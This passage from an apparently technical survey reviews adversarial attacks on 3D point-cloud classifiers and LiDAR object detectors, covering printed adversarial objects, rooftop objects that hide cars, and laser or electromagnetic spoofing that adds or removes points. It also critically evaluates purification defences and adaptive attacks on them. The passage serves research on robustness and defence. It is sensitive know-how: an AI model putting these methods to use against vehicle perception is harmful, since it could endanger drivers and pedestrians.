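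The attacker could use fewer queries by searching only low-frequency changes to the shape. Using the 100 lowest-frequency patterns leaves 300 numbers to adjust, and about 160 queries are enough to find a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the best one in that smaller search space. This helps only if low-frequency changes can fool the victim, and AOF's transfer rates suggest that they often can.

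## Attacks with physical objects and against LiDAR sensors

In the attacks described so far, the classifier reads a file that the attacker has edited. A self-driving car gets its point cloud from its own scanner, so the attacker has to change what the scanner measures. A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses in set directions and times the echoes. If an echo arrives after time $\tau$, the surface is at distance $c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Every scan samples new points from the side of the object facing the scanner, so edits to individual points are lost. The measured distances are also typically off by a few centimetres.

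A scan also gives each object far fewer points than the 1,024 in a typical ModelNet40 cloud. The Velodyne VLP-16, a common research scanner, has 16 beams spaced 2° apart vertically and takes a reading every 0.1° to 0.4° as it turns. With readings every 0.2°, a 75-centimetre cube 7 metres away gets about 90 points. At 20 metres, neighbouring beams are 70 centimetres apart, and the cube gets about 10.

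An attacker can shape an object so that scans of it fool the model, or send signals into the scanner to add and remove points.

### Optimising a shape through a simulated scan

The object starts as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and the attacker adjusts the positions of the triangles' corners. Printing and scanning a new version after every gradient step would take far too long, so the attacker simulates the scanner. A beam that leaves the scanner at $o$ in direction $d$ hits a triangle with corner $v$ and normal $n$ at the point

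$$p = o + t\,d, \qquad t = \frac{(v - o)\cdot n}{d \cdot n}$$

Moving the triangle changes $t$, so the measured point moves only along its beam. The attacker can backpropagate the model's loss through $p$ to the corners of the mesh. The resulting gradient doesn't account for a beam that passes the object's edge and hits something behind it, because the measured distance then jumps.

A shape tuned to one scan may fail when the scanner moves slightly. The usual remedy is to average the loss over many random positions and rotations, a method called expectation over transformation. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this on a traffic cone placed 5 to 35 metres ahead of a car in recorded scenes. The method raised the attack's success rate from about 80% to about 96%.

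### Printed objects that fool classifiers

GeoA3's objects were printed from surfaces reconstructed from altered point clouds, and the reconstruction removed much of the attack's effect. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, avoid this step by altering the mesh directly. When they sampled new points from the altered surfaces by computer, their targeted attack succeeded on 98.45% of objects against PointNet, 99.58% against PointNet++ and 84.16% against DGCNN. The attack by Tsai and colleagues, which reconstructs a surface as GeoA3 does, succeeded on only 14.78% of objects against PointNet, a lower rate than GeoA3's.

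To keep the object looking natural, the attack penalises changes in Gaussian curvature. At a corner of the mesh, this is

$$K = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A}$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles of the triangles that meet there and $A$ is the area around the corner. Six equilateral triangles meeting on a flat surface have angles that add up to 360°, so $K$ is zero. If the corner rises by half a side length, each angle shrinks to about 53° and the sum to about 319°, so $K$ becomes positive.

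Miao and colleagues call the attack isometric because it is supposed to bend the surface without stretching it. Their theorem that nearly equal curvature guarantees nearly equal lengths doesn't hold in general, since a flat sheet stretched to twice its length has zero curvature before and after. The penalty still discourages bumps and spikes, which may be why the objects look smoother.

They also replace the average over random poses with a search for the poses in which the attack works worst, and optimise the shape for those. They printed 50 objects made with this method and 50 made with the ordinary average, then scanned them with a 3D scanner. The first group fooled PointNet 80.12% of the time and the second 72.36%. Fifty objects with one result each can only give multiples of 2%, so some objects must have counted more than once. The gap is equivalent to about four objects out of 50, which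 is weak evidence that searching for the worst poses helps. There is better evidence that printing weakens the attack only slightly, since the rates before printing were 82.50% and 76.20%.

### Objects on car roofs

A self-driving car needs a detector that draws a box around each object in a scene and gives each box a confidence score. To hide a car from the detector, an attacker has to suppress every box that roughly fits the car.

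Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed objects that hide a car when placed on its roof. Each object has to work on any car in any scene. They minimise

$$\sum_{y} -\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1 - s_y)$$

plus a penalty for rough surfaces. Here $y^*$ is the car's true box, $y$ is a box proposed by the detector and $s_y$ is its confidence. IoU (intersection over union) is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A box with confidence 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 contributes 1.84 to the sum, while one with confidence 0.3 and an IoU of 0.2 contributes only 0.07. The attack therefore concentrates on boxes that are both confident and accurate.

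Some detectors sort the points into cells in a way that blocks gradients. Tu and colleagues attacked these with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the detector's outputs. It keeps the best of 16 candidate shapes and recombines the others with random changes. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm worked about as well as following the gradient.

The objects were tested in simulation on 6,544 cars from KITTI, a set of recorded drives. The results count only cars that the detector had found before the attack. The objects hid 77.3% of these cars from the PIXOR detector, 80.9% from a variant of it, 57.5% from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so the attack almost never worked on cars close to the scanner, which produce too many boxes to suppress.

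"Hid" overstates the result in some of these cases, because Tu and colleagues count a car as found only if the IoU exceeds 0.7. On a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size that sits 80 centimetres too far forward would count as a miss, although a self-driving car would still brake for it. The attack also lowers the share of cars found at the other thresholds they plot.

The objects were also large, with size limits of 1.4 metres in width and 1 metre in height. But ordinary roof cargo also hid cars from PIXOR. An unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars, and moving its surface by at most 3 centimetres along each axis raised this to 68.6%. For a canoe, the rate rose from 26.9% to 59.5%.

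### Fooling the camera and the scanner together

Many self-driving systems combine LiDAR with cameras, on the assumption that an attack on one sensor will not affect the other. Cao, Wang and colleagues attacked both with a single object, since changing its shape alters both the camera image and the LiDAR scan. They tested models from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source self-driving systems, and counted an attack as successful only if both the LiDAR model and the camera model missed the object, so that no fixed rule for combining their outputs could recover it.

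Apollo's LiDAR models take summaries as input, such as the number of points in each cell, rather than the points themselves. A count has no useful gradient, so Cao, Wang and colleagues replaced each cell's sharp border with a gradual one, which lets a point near the edge belong partly to the cell. Their attack then always hid the traffic cone from the models, while a genetic algorithm succeeded 9% of the time and random changes of similar size succeeded 8% of the time.

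They then ran increasingly realistic tests:

| Test | Object | Result with the altered object | Result with an ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by computer to 100 recorded scenes | Cone, bench or toy car | Missed in 91–100% of scenes | Always detected |
| Real road, LiDAR only | 75-centimetre cube | Missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
| Indoor model road, LiDAR and camera | Small traffic cone | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
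| Driving simulator | Traffic cone | 100 collisions in 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

The road test had the most realistic sensor conditions, but it covered only one printed cube, one road and an older Apollo model, and successive frames of the same object are not independent trials. The indoor cone was the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about 7 metres to brake, so the indoor test did not cover distances at which the car could detect the cone in time to avoid a crash.

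The attack could move each corner of the cone's mesh by at most 2 centimetres along each axis, and the reported averages show that nearly every corner moved almost that far on all three. To the 105 people surveyed, the altered cone seemed about as innocent as an ordinary one. Slightly battered cones are common on roads, which helps the attacker more than a tight limit on the changes does.

### Adding and removing points with light

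A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, and it will also register a false echo that arrives at a plausible time. To create one, the attacker detects the sensor's pulses, waits and fires a laser back. Each extra 10 nanoseconds of delay puts the false point 1.5 metres further away.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that they could reliably make a VLP-16 LiDAR report about 60 false points within an angle of 8°. They first tried simple patterns such as a fake wall, but Apollo's detector didn't report an obstacle for any of them, so they optimised the pattern's rotation, distance and height to make it detect one directly ahead. The search often got stuck, so they started it from many positions, which raised the average success rate across different numbers of points from 18.9%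 to 43.3%. With 60 points, the success rate reached about 75%.

Sixty added points are enough, even though a real vehicle at this distance can have around a thousand, because the detector merges them with many reflections from the ground. In one case, the attackers added 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283. Apollo processes the scene as a view from above, which loses much of the height information that would have separated the added points from the ground.

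The false points came from a real scanner, but Cao, Zhou and colleagues added them to the recorded scans by computer. All 300 test scans came from the same 30-second drive, so they are very similar. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a car slow from 43 km/h to a stop within one second, a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than most road tyres allow. The simulator has no physics engine and assumes that the car does exactly what the software plans, so the test shows that the software made a dangerous decision but not how a real car would move.

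An earlier attack required knowledge of the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced one that places a false vehicle ahead of the autonomous car without knowledge of the model. The paper also proposes a check based on occlusion. A solid car should block the beams that hit it, so readings from behind a supposed car are a reason to doubt that the car is real.

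Hiding a real object is at least as dangerous as adding a false one. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumes an attacker who can displace up to 200 points within 10°, and moves an object's points outside its bounding box so that the detector misses it. *You Can't See Me* (2022) removes the points instead. Scanners discard echoes from very short distances, and many keep only the strongest echo from each pulse. A strong false echo that appears to come from within that range therefore replaces the real one and is then discarded, so the scanner records no point.

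Spoofing has become much more powerful since 2019. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), which studies attacks on the software that estimates a vehicle's position, reports that the strongest laser attack can control 99% of the points within 83°, or about 7,000 points. The strongest removal attack clears nearly everything within 80°. Attackers no longer need an optimised pattern of 60 points to imitate a car.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference instead of light, which removes the need for precise aim. The paper tests the attack on five commercial scanners and five detectors, partly by emulation and partly with real equipment. The attack added more than 16,000 false points to a VLP-16 scanner and could switch it off. For laser attacks on the same scanner, the paper gives a maximum of under 3,000 points, which conflicts with the 7,000 above unless the two figures come from different attacks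 or settings. The interference could hide an object from 5 metres away. A car moving at 50 km/h would be within that range of a roadside device for about 0.7 seconds, so an attacker would probably need to drive alongside or hide the device on the car.

### What a complete vehicle adds

None of these object-detection studies tested a complete self-driving car while it was driving itself. Cao, Wang and colleagues say they ruled this out because of cost and safety, and people drove the car in their road test. Cao, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that aiming a laser at a moving car's scanner is difficult and that only road tests could show whether it is feasible.

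These tests also left out parts of a complete car. Its software tracks objects over time, so it may keep track of a cone that disappears for a few frames. Radar might detect an object that the camera and LiDAR miss, although its signal also depends on the object's shape. Automatic emergency braking is another possible backup, but Cao, Wang and colleagues cite tests in which it failed to prevent 60% of crashes. The attacks on Apollo also provide little evidence about software that companies keep secret, or about systems that use a neural network to combine the sensors.

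### Are newer detectors harder to fool?

Most of the detectors above are several years old. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues compare two older detectors with two recent ones. PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt sort points into vertical columns called pillars, while CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D use small boxes called voxels. All the paper's attacks edit recorded scans. Four are white-box attacks, which add, move or delete points or disrupt the detector's internal features.

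The table shows how much average precision each detector lost on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The first number in each cell is for cars, and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Points added | Points moved | Points deleted | Features disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
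| PointPillars (older) | 85.4% / 36.5% | 10.0% / 23.9% | 25.9% / 17.7% | 8.6% / 26.1% |
| PillarNeSt (recent) | 32.2% / 54.8% | 20.2% / 38.9% | 24.6% / 41.1% | 8.0% / 19.4% |
| CenterPoint (older) | 3.9% / 21.9% | 65.5% / 85.8% | 15.1% / 31.7% | 16.6% / 41.9% |
| FocalFormer3D (recent) | 7.8% / 31.8% | 38.9% / 81.5% | 20.6% / 34.8% | 17.5% / 30.1% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, but the table supports this only roughly. On average across the four attacks, the recent detectors lost about 21% on cars, compared with 25% for CenterPoint and 32% for PointPillars. For pedestrians and riders, FocalFormer3D did no better than CenterPoint, and PillarNeSt lost 39%, compared with 26% for PointPillars.

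These losses are relative, however, and the detectors start from very different scores. On unaltered scans, PillarNeSt scores 66.9 over all classes and PointPillars 35.9. If each lost the share just given for pedestrians and riders, PillarNeSt would score about 41 and PointPillars about 27, so a newer detector can be just as easy to degrade and still find more objects under attack.

The type of cell seems to matter more than the detector's age. Pillar detectors coped much better with moved points but worse with added points. They may cope better with moved points because a small shift, especially up or down, usually leaves a point in the same column. In an earlier experiment, Tu and colleagues isolated the effect of cell type better by changing only how PIXOR represents its input. The version with pillars was much harder to fool with rooftop objects.

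Most attacks worked less well on objects near the scanner, which have more points, but attacks that moved points or disrupted features worked about as well within 20 metres as further away. Chandorkar and colleagues didn't test whether a printed object or a laser could produce the same changes.

The fifth attack, a black-box method called LiDAttack, hardly worked. No detector lost more than 2.6% on nuScenes. One weak attack can't show that the models are robust to black-box attacks in general, although Chandorkar and colleagues take this result as evidence that they are. A black-box search also produced the rooftop objects that hid 57.5% of cars from PointPillars, one of the four detectors on which LiDAttack failed.

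## Defences that clean the point cloud before classification

Purification defences process each point cloud before classification to try to remove any adversarial changes. They leave the classifier unchanged, and one purifier can in principle protect several classifiers. The purifier receives only the altered cloud, with no record of which points the attacker changed, so it needs a rule or a learned model of what ordinary objects look like.

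### Removing isolated points

Statistical outlier removal, the filter that undid most of the early attacks in Wen and colleagues' tests, was originally a way to tidy up raw 3D scans. For each point $x_i$ it computes the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, then the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages over the whole cloud. It keeps a point only if

$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha\sigma, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

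*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.1$. If the average distances have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the cut-off is 0.051, and the filter removes a point that is 0.1 away from its neighbours. The filter also deletes some genuine points from every cloud. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 14% of the points in an unaltered cloud would exceed the cut-off. Even so, PointNet's accuracy on unaltered clouds fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%.

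The outlier-removal filter raised PointNet's accuracy from 0.7% to 81.4% against the point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues. Deleting 500 points at random was enough to undo most of the adversarial examples, raising accuracy to 64.7%. Outlier removal does better because it more often deletes the points that the attacker moved furthest.

With $k = 2$, a point passes the rule if just two others are close to it, so the filter keeps a compact group of added points. The cut-off also depends on the cloud that the attacker supplies. If the attacker adds 50 decoys to the cloud in the example, each 0.3 from its nearest neighbours, the mean rises to 0.052, the standard deviation to 0.056 and the cut-off to about 0.11. The filter then deletes the decoys but keeps the point at 0.1, which it would have deleted without them.

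### Rebuilding the surface

DUP-Net follows the filter with an upsampling network, which learns from 3D models to turn a sparse cloud into a denser, more even one. The idea is that the new points will lie on the object's true surface and restore some of the detail that the filter or the attacker removed. These are the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report for PointNet:

| Attack | No defence | Filter only | Upsampling only | DUP-Net |
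|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Points shifted | 0.7% | 81.4% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Points added (Hausdorff) | 12.7% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| 200 points deleted | 39.1% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 43.7% |

The filter provides nearly all the protection against attacks that shift or add points. It makes deletion attacks slightly more effective because it removes even more of the object. Upsampling helps a little against deletion, but it can't restore a missing part because it places new points close to existing ones.

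The extra density reduces the accuracy of networks that rely on the spacing of points. In *IF-Defense*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020) found that DUP-Net cut DGCNN's accuracy on unaltered clouds from 91.49% to 53.54%. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect with transferred attacks. When they gave DGCNN clouds altered to fool PointNet, it classified 91.2% correctly on its own but only 40.7% after DUP-Net had processed them. They concluded that the defence suits only attacks computed on the protected classifier itself. But a defender can't tell which kind of attack a cloud contains, if any.

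IF-Defense, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, also starts with outlier removal but then moves the remaining points instead of adding many new ones. It uses a network $f$ that learned the shapes of objects from unaltered examples. The network summarises the whole cloud in a code $z$, and for any position $x$ it estimates the probability that $x$ lies inside the object. The surface is where this probability equals 0.2. IF-Defense then takes 200 gradient steps to minimise

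$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f(z, x_i),\, 0.2\big) - \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\, e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / h^2}$$

The first term is a cross-entropy loss, which pulls each point towards the estimated surface. The second term spreads the points out, which matters when an attacker has slid them along the surface. With $h = 0.03$, it pushes apart neighbours that are closer than about 0.02. Beyond that distance it pulls them together, with a force that soon fades.

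Wu and colleagues also tried building a mesh from the estimated surface and sampling new points from it. In one example, the mesh left out a chair's thin legs, and PointNet classified the result as a monitor. Moving the original points avoids this error because the network's estimate is nearly constant where it has missed a part, so the first term has almost no gradient there and the points stay where they are.

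IF-Defense does best against point deletion, where DUP-Net is weak. After 200 points were deleted, PointNet's accuracy was 40.2% without a defence, 46.9% with DUP-Net and 64.6% with IF-Defense. In Naderi and Bajić's illustration of a cloud with 200 points deleted, outlier removal leaves the cloud sparse, DUP-Net makes it much denser, and IF-Defense makes it smooth and nearly even. Wu and colleagues also changed the classifier, training it on a mixture of original and cleaned clouds, because cleaning otherwise reduced its accuracy on unaltered objects by up to 5%.

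### Attackers who know about the defence

In nearly all of these tests, the attacker computed the altered cloud against the classifier alone, without knowing that a purifier would process it. Such tests show that existing adversarial examples are fragile, but not whether others could survive the cleaning. An adaptive attacker looks for those by including the defence in the computation.

The outlier filter interferes with that gradient computation because it either keeps a point or deletes it. A tiny movement usually doesn't change the decision, and at the cut-off the decision jumps, so neither case gives a useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues present this as an advantage of DUP-Net, but the harmful inputs may still exist even if the simplest way of finding them no longer works. A defence that hides or distorts gradients without making the model robust relies on gradient obfuscation.

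Attackers of image classifiers had already developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to get the output but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Sun and colleagues applied BPDA to DUP-Net by treating its filter as a fixed mask within each step of the attack. They recorded which points survived the filter and computed the gradient for those points through the upsampler and the classifier. After moving the points, they ran the filter again to update the mask. A small step changes the mask only slightly, so the approximation is good enough.

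The table shows the accuracy that remained after each version of their attack:

| Attack computed on | PointNet alone | With upsampling | With DUP-Net | Mean $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Classifier and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Classifier, upsampler and filter | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

Zhou and colleagues had reported the 84.5% in the first row, which fell to zero once the attacker took the filter into account. The successful attack had to move the points about twice as far, roughly 0.05 per point if they all move equally. DUP-Net therefore forced the attacker to make larger changes, at least for this method. Sun and colleagues say that people can hardly see the larger changes, but they support this only with pictures.

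Projected gradient descent reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% when each coordinate could change by at most 0.01. The paper calls this attack naive in one place and adaptive in another, so it isn't clear how much of the defence the attack's gradients accounted for.

GvG-PointNet++, published in 2020, puts the filter inside the network. For each small neighbourhood of points, the network predicts a gather vector, an arrow that should lead from the neighbourhood to the centre of the object. If the arrow misses the centre by 0.08 or more, the network masks the neighbourhood's features. For example, if a neighbourhood is at (0.5, 0, 0) on an object centred at the origin, an arrow of (−0.48, 0, 0) misses by 0.02, so the network keeps the features. If an attack changes the arrow to (−0.40, 0, 0), it misses by 0.10 and the network masks them.

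The original evaluation attacked only the classification loss, and the mask blocked part of its gradient. Sun and colleagues tried two other losses. The first raises the classification loss while keeping the vectors that determine the mask accurate, so the mask doesn't remove the altered features. The second ignores the classification and makes those vectors inaccurate, so the network discards too many genuine features to recognise the object. With changes limited to 0.05 per coordinate, accuracy was 5.4% under the original attack, 2.2% under the first new attack and 0.0% under the second.

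Sun and colleagues claim 100% success against both defences, but for GvG-PointNet++ this holds only at the larger perturbation limits. At a limit of 0.01 per coordinate, the network still classified 17.9% of the clouds correctly under the best attack. The defence was already weak, though, since the original attack had reduced accuracy to 30.6% at the same limit.

Wu and colleagues tested IF-Defense against an attacker who knew about it. They regarded both the filter and the 200 gradient steps as impossible to differentiate through, so their attack doesn't use the classifier's loss. Instead, it distorts the surface that the shape network predicts and relies on that distortion to cause misclassification. The best version of IF-Defense kept 60.1% to 65.9% accuracy across four classifiers, well below its results against ordinary point-shifting attacks.

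They describe this as a test of the worst case, but a single attack shows only that the true worst case is at least as bad. An attacker who also used the classifier's gradient could probably do more damage. Such an attacker could treat IF-Defense's correction to each point as a constant, much as Sun and colleagues treated the filter.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove noise. Its training adds random noise to ordinary shapes in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse each one. Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, use such a model as a purifier. They first add noise to the suspicious cloud $x'$:

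$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. If $a_t$ were 0.99, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, enough to mask an attack limited to 0.05. The network then estimates the noise and removes it step by step, and the result goes to the classifier. There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack without destroying the object. PointDP adds 10 steps of noise out of a possible 200.

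A noisy cloud has no colour or texture to guide the reconstruction, so the network also receives a code that summarises the whole object. An encoder computes this code from the altered cloud, which gives an attacker another target.

Sun, Nie and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 75.9% across six classifiers on ModelNet40, and an average drop in accuracy of 4.9 percentage points on unaltered clouds. The 75.9% matches the average of their results for projected gradient descent and AdvPC, attacks they computed on the classifiers without the purifier, so it doesn't measure robustness to attackers who knew about the purifier.

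Separate tests used adaptive attacks. One type pushes the encoder's code away from the code of the original object. Another, BPDA-PGD, approximates the gradient through the whole denoising process, and a related version averages over the random noise. The reported average accuracy under BPDA-PGD was 77.1% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 73.8% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.25. Projected gradient descent computed on the classifiers alone had left 78.5% and 75.0%, so full knowledge of the defence lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

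PointDP may be very robust, or BPDA-PGD may have failed to find useful gradients. The results for PointNet suggest the second explanation. Sun, Nie and colleagues call BPDA-PGD the strongest adaptive attack, but PointNet kept 77.1% and 78.9% accuracy against it under the two budgets, compared with about 69% to 70% against AdvPC. An attack that uses all the available information should reduce accuracy at least as much as one that uses less.

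Black-box attacks, which estimate gradients from the outputs, didn't do much better, but the purifier's random noise disturbs those estimates as well. Sun, Nie and colleagues found that gradient obfuscation can make adversarial training look better than it is, and they admit that PointDP also relies on it. They argue that obfuscation can still be a good defence if it is complicated enough, but they don't rule out that a stronger attack will break it.

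The adaptive and black-box tests also used a random subset of 128 clouds because each attack requires a lot of computation. At an accuracy of 75%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so differences of one or two points for a single classifier mean little.

In *PCLD*, Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to the classifier's internal features. They assume that an adversarial change grows as it passes through the network, so anything left after cleaning the input will grow again. They train a separate diffusion model on the features of each of the classifier's three or four main layers. PCLD cleans the input, computes the first layer's features, cleans them, and repeats this for each later layer. The classifier needs no retraining.

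They compared PCLD with the older purifiers under projected gradient descent (PCT is the transformer from the section on transfer):

| Classifier | Budget measured in | IF-Defense | PointDP | PCLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 79.4% | 70.4% | 72.1% |
| PointNet | $\ell_2$ | 78.3% | 33.7% | 51.9% |
| PCT | $\ell_\infty$ | 72.1% | 55.6% | 69.3% |
| PCT | $\ell_2$ | 81.0% | 62.0% | 73.7% |
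| CurveNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 66.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| CurveNet | $\ell_2$ | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.9% |

PCLD beats PointDP in every row, but the much older IF-Defense beats both in five of the six rows. Sun, Nie and colleagues instead found PointDP 12.6 points ahead of IF-Defense on average. PointDP's 33.7% for PointNet is less than half of what its developers reported for the same kind of attack, so the 75.9% average doesn't hold in other experimental settings.

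The results for both diffusion methods are probably also too favourable, because Gülşen and colleagues chose the number of noise steps separately for each combination of classifier and attack. A real defender would have to choose one setting before seeing the attack. With CurveNet as the classifier, for example, PCLD uses 5 steps against the attack by Xiang and colleagues and 100 against projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

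Gülşen and colleagues report no attack that takes the purifier into account, so their figures apply to an attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know about the cleaning. DUP-Net passed the same kind of test with 84.5%. Cleaning several layers may make gradients harder to compute, but it is unknown whether it also makes the classifier more robust.

### Two purifiers from 2026

*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to filtering and needs no training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and separates the overall shape from the fine detail by frequency, as the frequency-based attacks do. It uses wavelets, which are patterns limited to one region and one range of frequencies, because an ordinary frequency pattern covers the whole object and removing one would blur undamaged regions too.

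They argue for targeting fine detail because attackers can move points further there for the same visible change. They added perturbations of equal total size in ten frequency bands. The Chamfer distance hardly varied between bands, but the earth mover's distance fell as the frequency rose. An attacker who wants to keep the earth mover's distance small should therefore prefer fine patterns. Other attackers don't need fine patterns. HiT-ADV, for example, deforms whole regions smoothly.

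PWAVEP gives each point a suspicion score with two parts. The first measures how strongly the fine wavelets at that point affect the classifier's loss, using the classifier's prediction in place of the unknown correct label, and the second measures how unusual the spacing is around the point. PWAVEP deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores. For the next 9%, it sets the wavelet band with the strongest influence to zero.

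On ModelNet40, PointNet's accuracy after cleaning was:

| Attack | Outlier removal | Plain low-pass filter | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 62.3% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| Shape-invariant | 63.1% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| HiT-ADV | 59.6% | 60.1% | 66.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered clouds fell by about one percentage point. The low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from the whole cloud, also did better than outlier removal, which supports the idea that these attacks rely on fine detail. Of the five attacks, PWAVEP scored lowest against HiT-ADV in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset, which fits the same idea if HiT-ADV relies less on fine detail.

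Li and colleagues say they consider the most threatening setting, in which the attacker has full access to the model and the data. But the model here is only the classifier, and they report no attack on the classifier and purifier together. Such an attack looks feasible, because the cleaning blocks gradients outright only where it chooses points and bands, and an attacker could hold this choice fixed at each step, as with DUP-Net. An attacker could also use smooth deformations or spread the change over far more than 10% of the points.

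Where PWAVEP uses a fixed procedure, the method of Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, learns the correction from examples. APC stands for adversarial point counterattack. A small network reads the altered cloud $x'$ and outputs a displacement for every point, $C(x')$, which should cancel the attacker's change:

$$\tilde x = x' + C(x')$$

The cleaning network combines features of each point's neighbourhood with a summary of the whole object. It trains on pairs of clouds, one original and one altered, while the classifier stays frozen. The loss favours correct classification, a small Chamfer distance between the cleaned cloud and the original, and similar internal classifier features for the two clouds. Outliers are removed before the cloud enters the network.

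A cleaning network trained on a single attack mostly learns to undo that attack. On ModelNet40, it restored accuracy to an average of 86.2% against the attack it had seen but only 74.8% against others. Jung and colleagues therefore trained their defence, APC, on three attacks: HiT-ADV, point deletion and the attack by Tsai and colleagues. Across eleven attacks on PointNet, accuracy averaged 84.7% with APC and 80.6% with IF-Defense.

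The eleven include the three used in training. On the other eight, going by the paper's table, APC's lead over IF-Defense shrinks from 4.1 to 2.3 percentage points for PointNet and from 2.0 to 0.6 for DGCNN. APC's performance also depends somewhat on the classifier used in training. APC trained with DGCNN averaged 77.2% when protecting PointNet, less than IF-Defense.

APC's practical advantages are clearer. It cleans a cloud in 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense, and it works on real scans. On the version of ScanObjectNN without background points, PointNet averaged 76.1% accuracy with APC and 42.2% with IF-Defense. Most of that gap exists even without attacks, because IF-Defense reduced PointNet's accuracy on unaltered scans from 80.4% to 43.3%. IF-Defense's shape network was trained on complete, computer-designed objects, which probably explains why it performs poorly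 on real scans, which have noise and missing points. Plain outlier removal averaged 69.4%, so it is a better baseline than IF-Defense on this dataset.

Jung and colleagues compute their untargeted white-box attacks, which they call the most challenging scenario for a defender, against the classifier alone. The main paper reports no attack that also goes through APC. Such an adaptive attack would be easier to compute here than against any other purifier in this section, because APC is a single small network and an attacker can join it to the classifier and compute gradients through both. Only the outlier filter in front of APC needs the fixed mask. The 84.7% therefore measures only how well APC undoes attacks that weren't designed to survive it.

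### How the strength of the attack changes the result

Even without adaptive attacks, the same defence can look strong or weak depending on the attack. Three of the papers tested IF-Defense against projected gradient descent computed on the bare classifier. Each cell gives the accuracy with IF-Defense first and without any defence second:

| Tests by | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
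| Sun, Nie and colleagues | 66.4% / about 0% | 73.2% / about 0% | 52.9% / about 0% |
| Gülşen and colleagues | 79.4% / 4.1% | 72.7% / 0.1% | 71.4% / 0.8% |
| Jung and colleagues | 83.8% / 11.7% | 85.9% / 48.2% | 85.6% / 30.6% |

The budgets and trained networks differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, IF-Defense did best in the tests where the attack did the least damage to an undefended classifier. Under the attack in the last row, PointNet++ was still right nearly half the time without any cleaning.

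The point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues was even weaker in those tests, leaving an undefended PointNet++ with 80.9% accuracy, only about 8 points below its accuracy on unaltered clouds. Wu and colleagues' version of the attack had reduced the same type of network to 0%. APC's average of 84.9% on PointNet++ therefore includes attacks that had lowered accuracy only slightly before purification.

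## Defences that change the classifier's training or design

A purifier leaves the classifier as it is. The alternative is to make the classifier itself harder to fool, and the usual method is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered objects correctly. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

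The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change $\delta$ in a permitted set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed objects, with the loss averaged over the training set. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) approximate it. With seven steps, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

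### Why the pooling step matters

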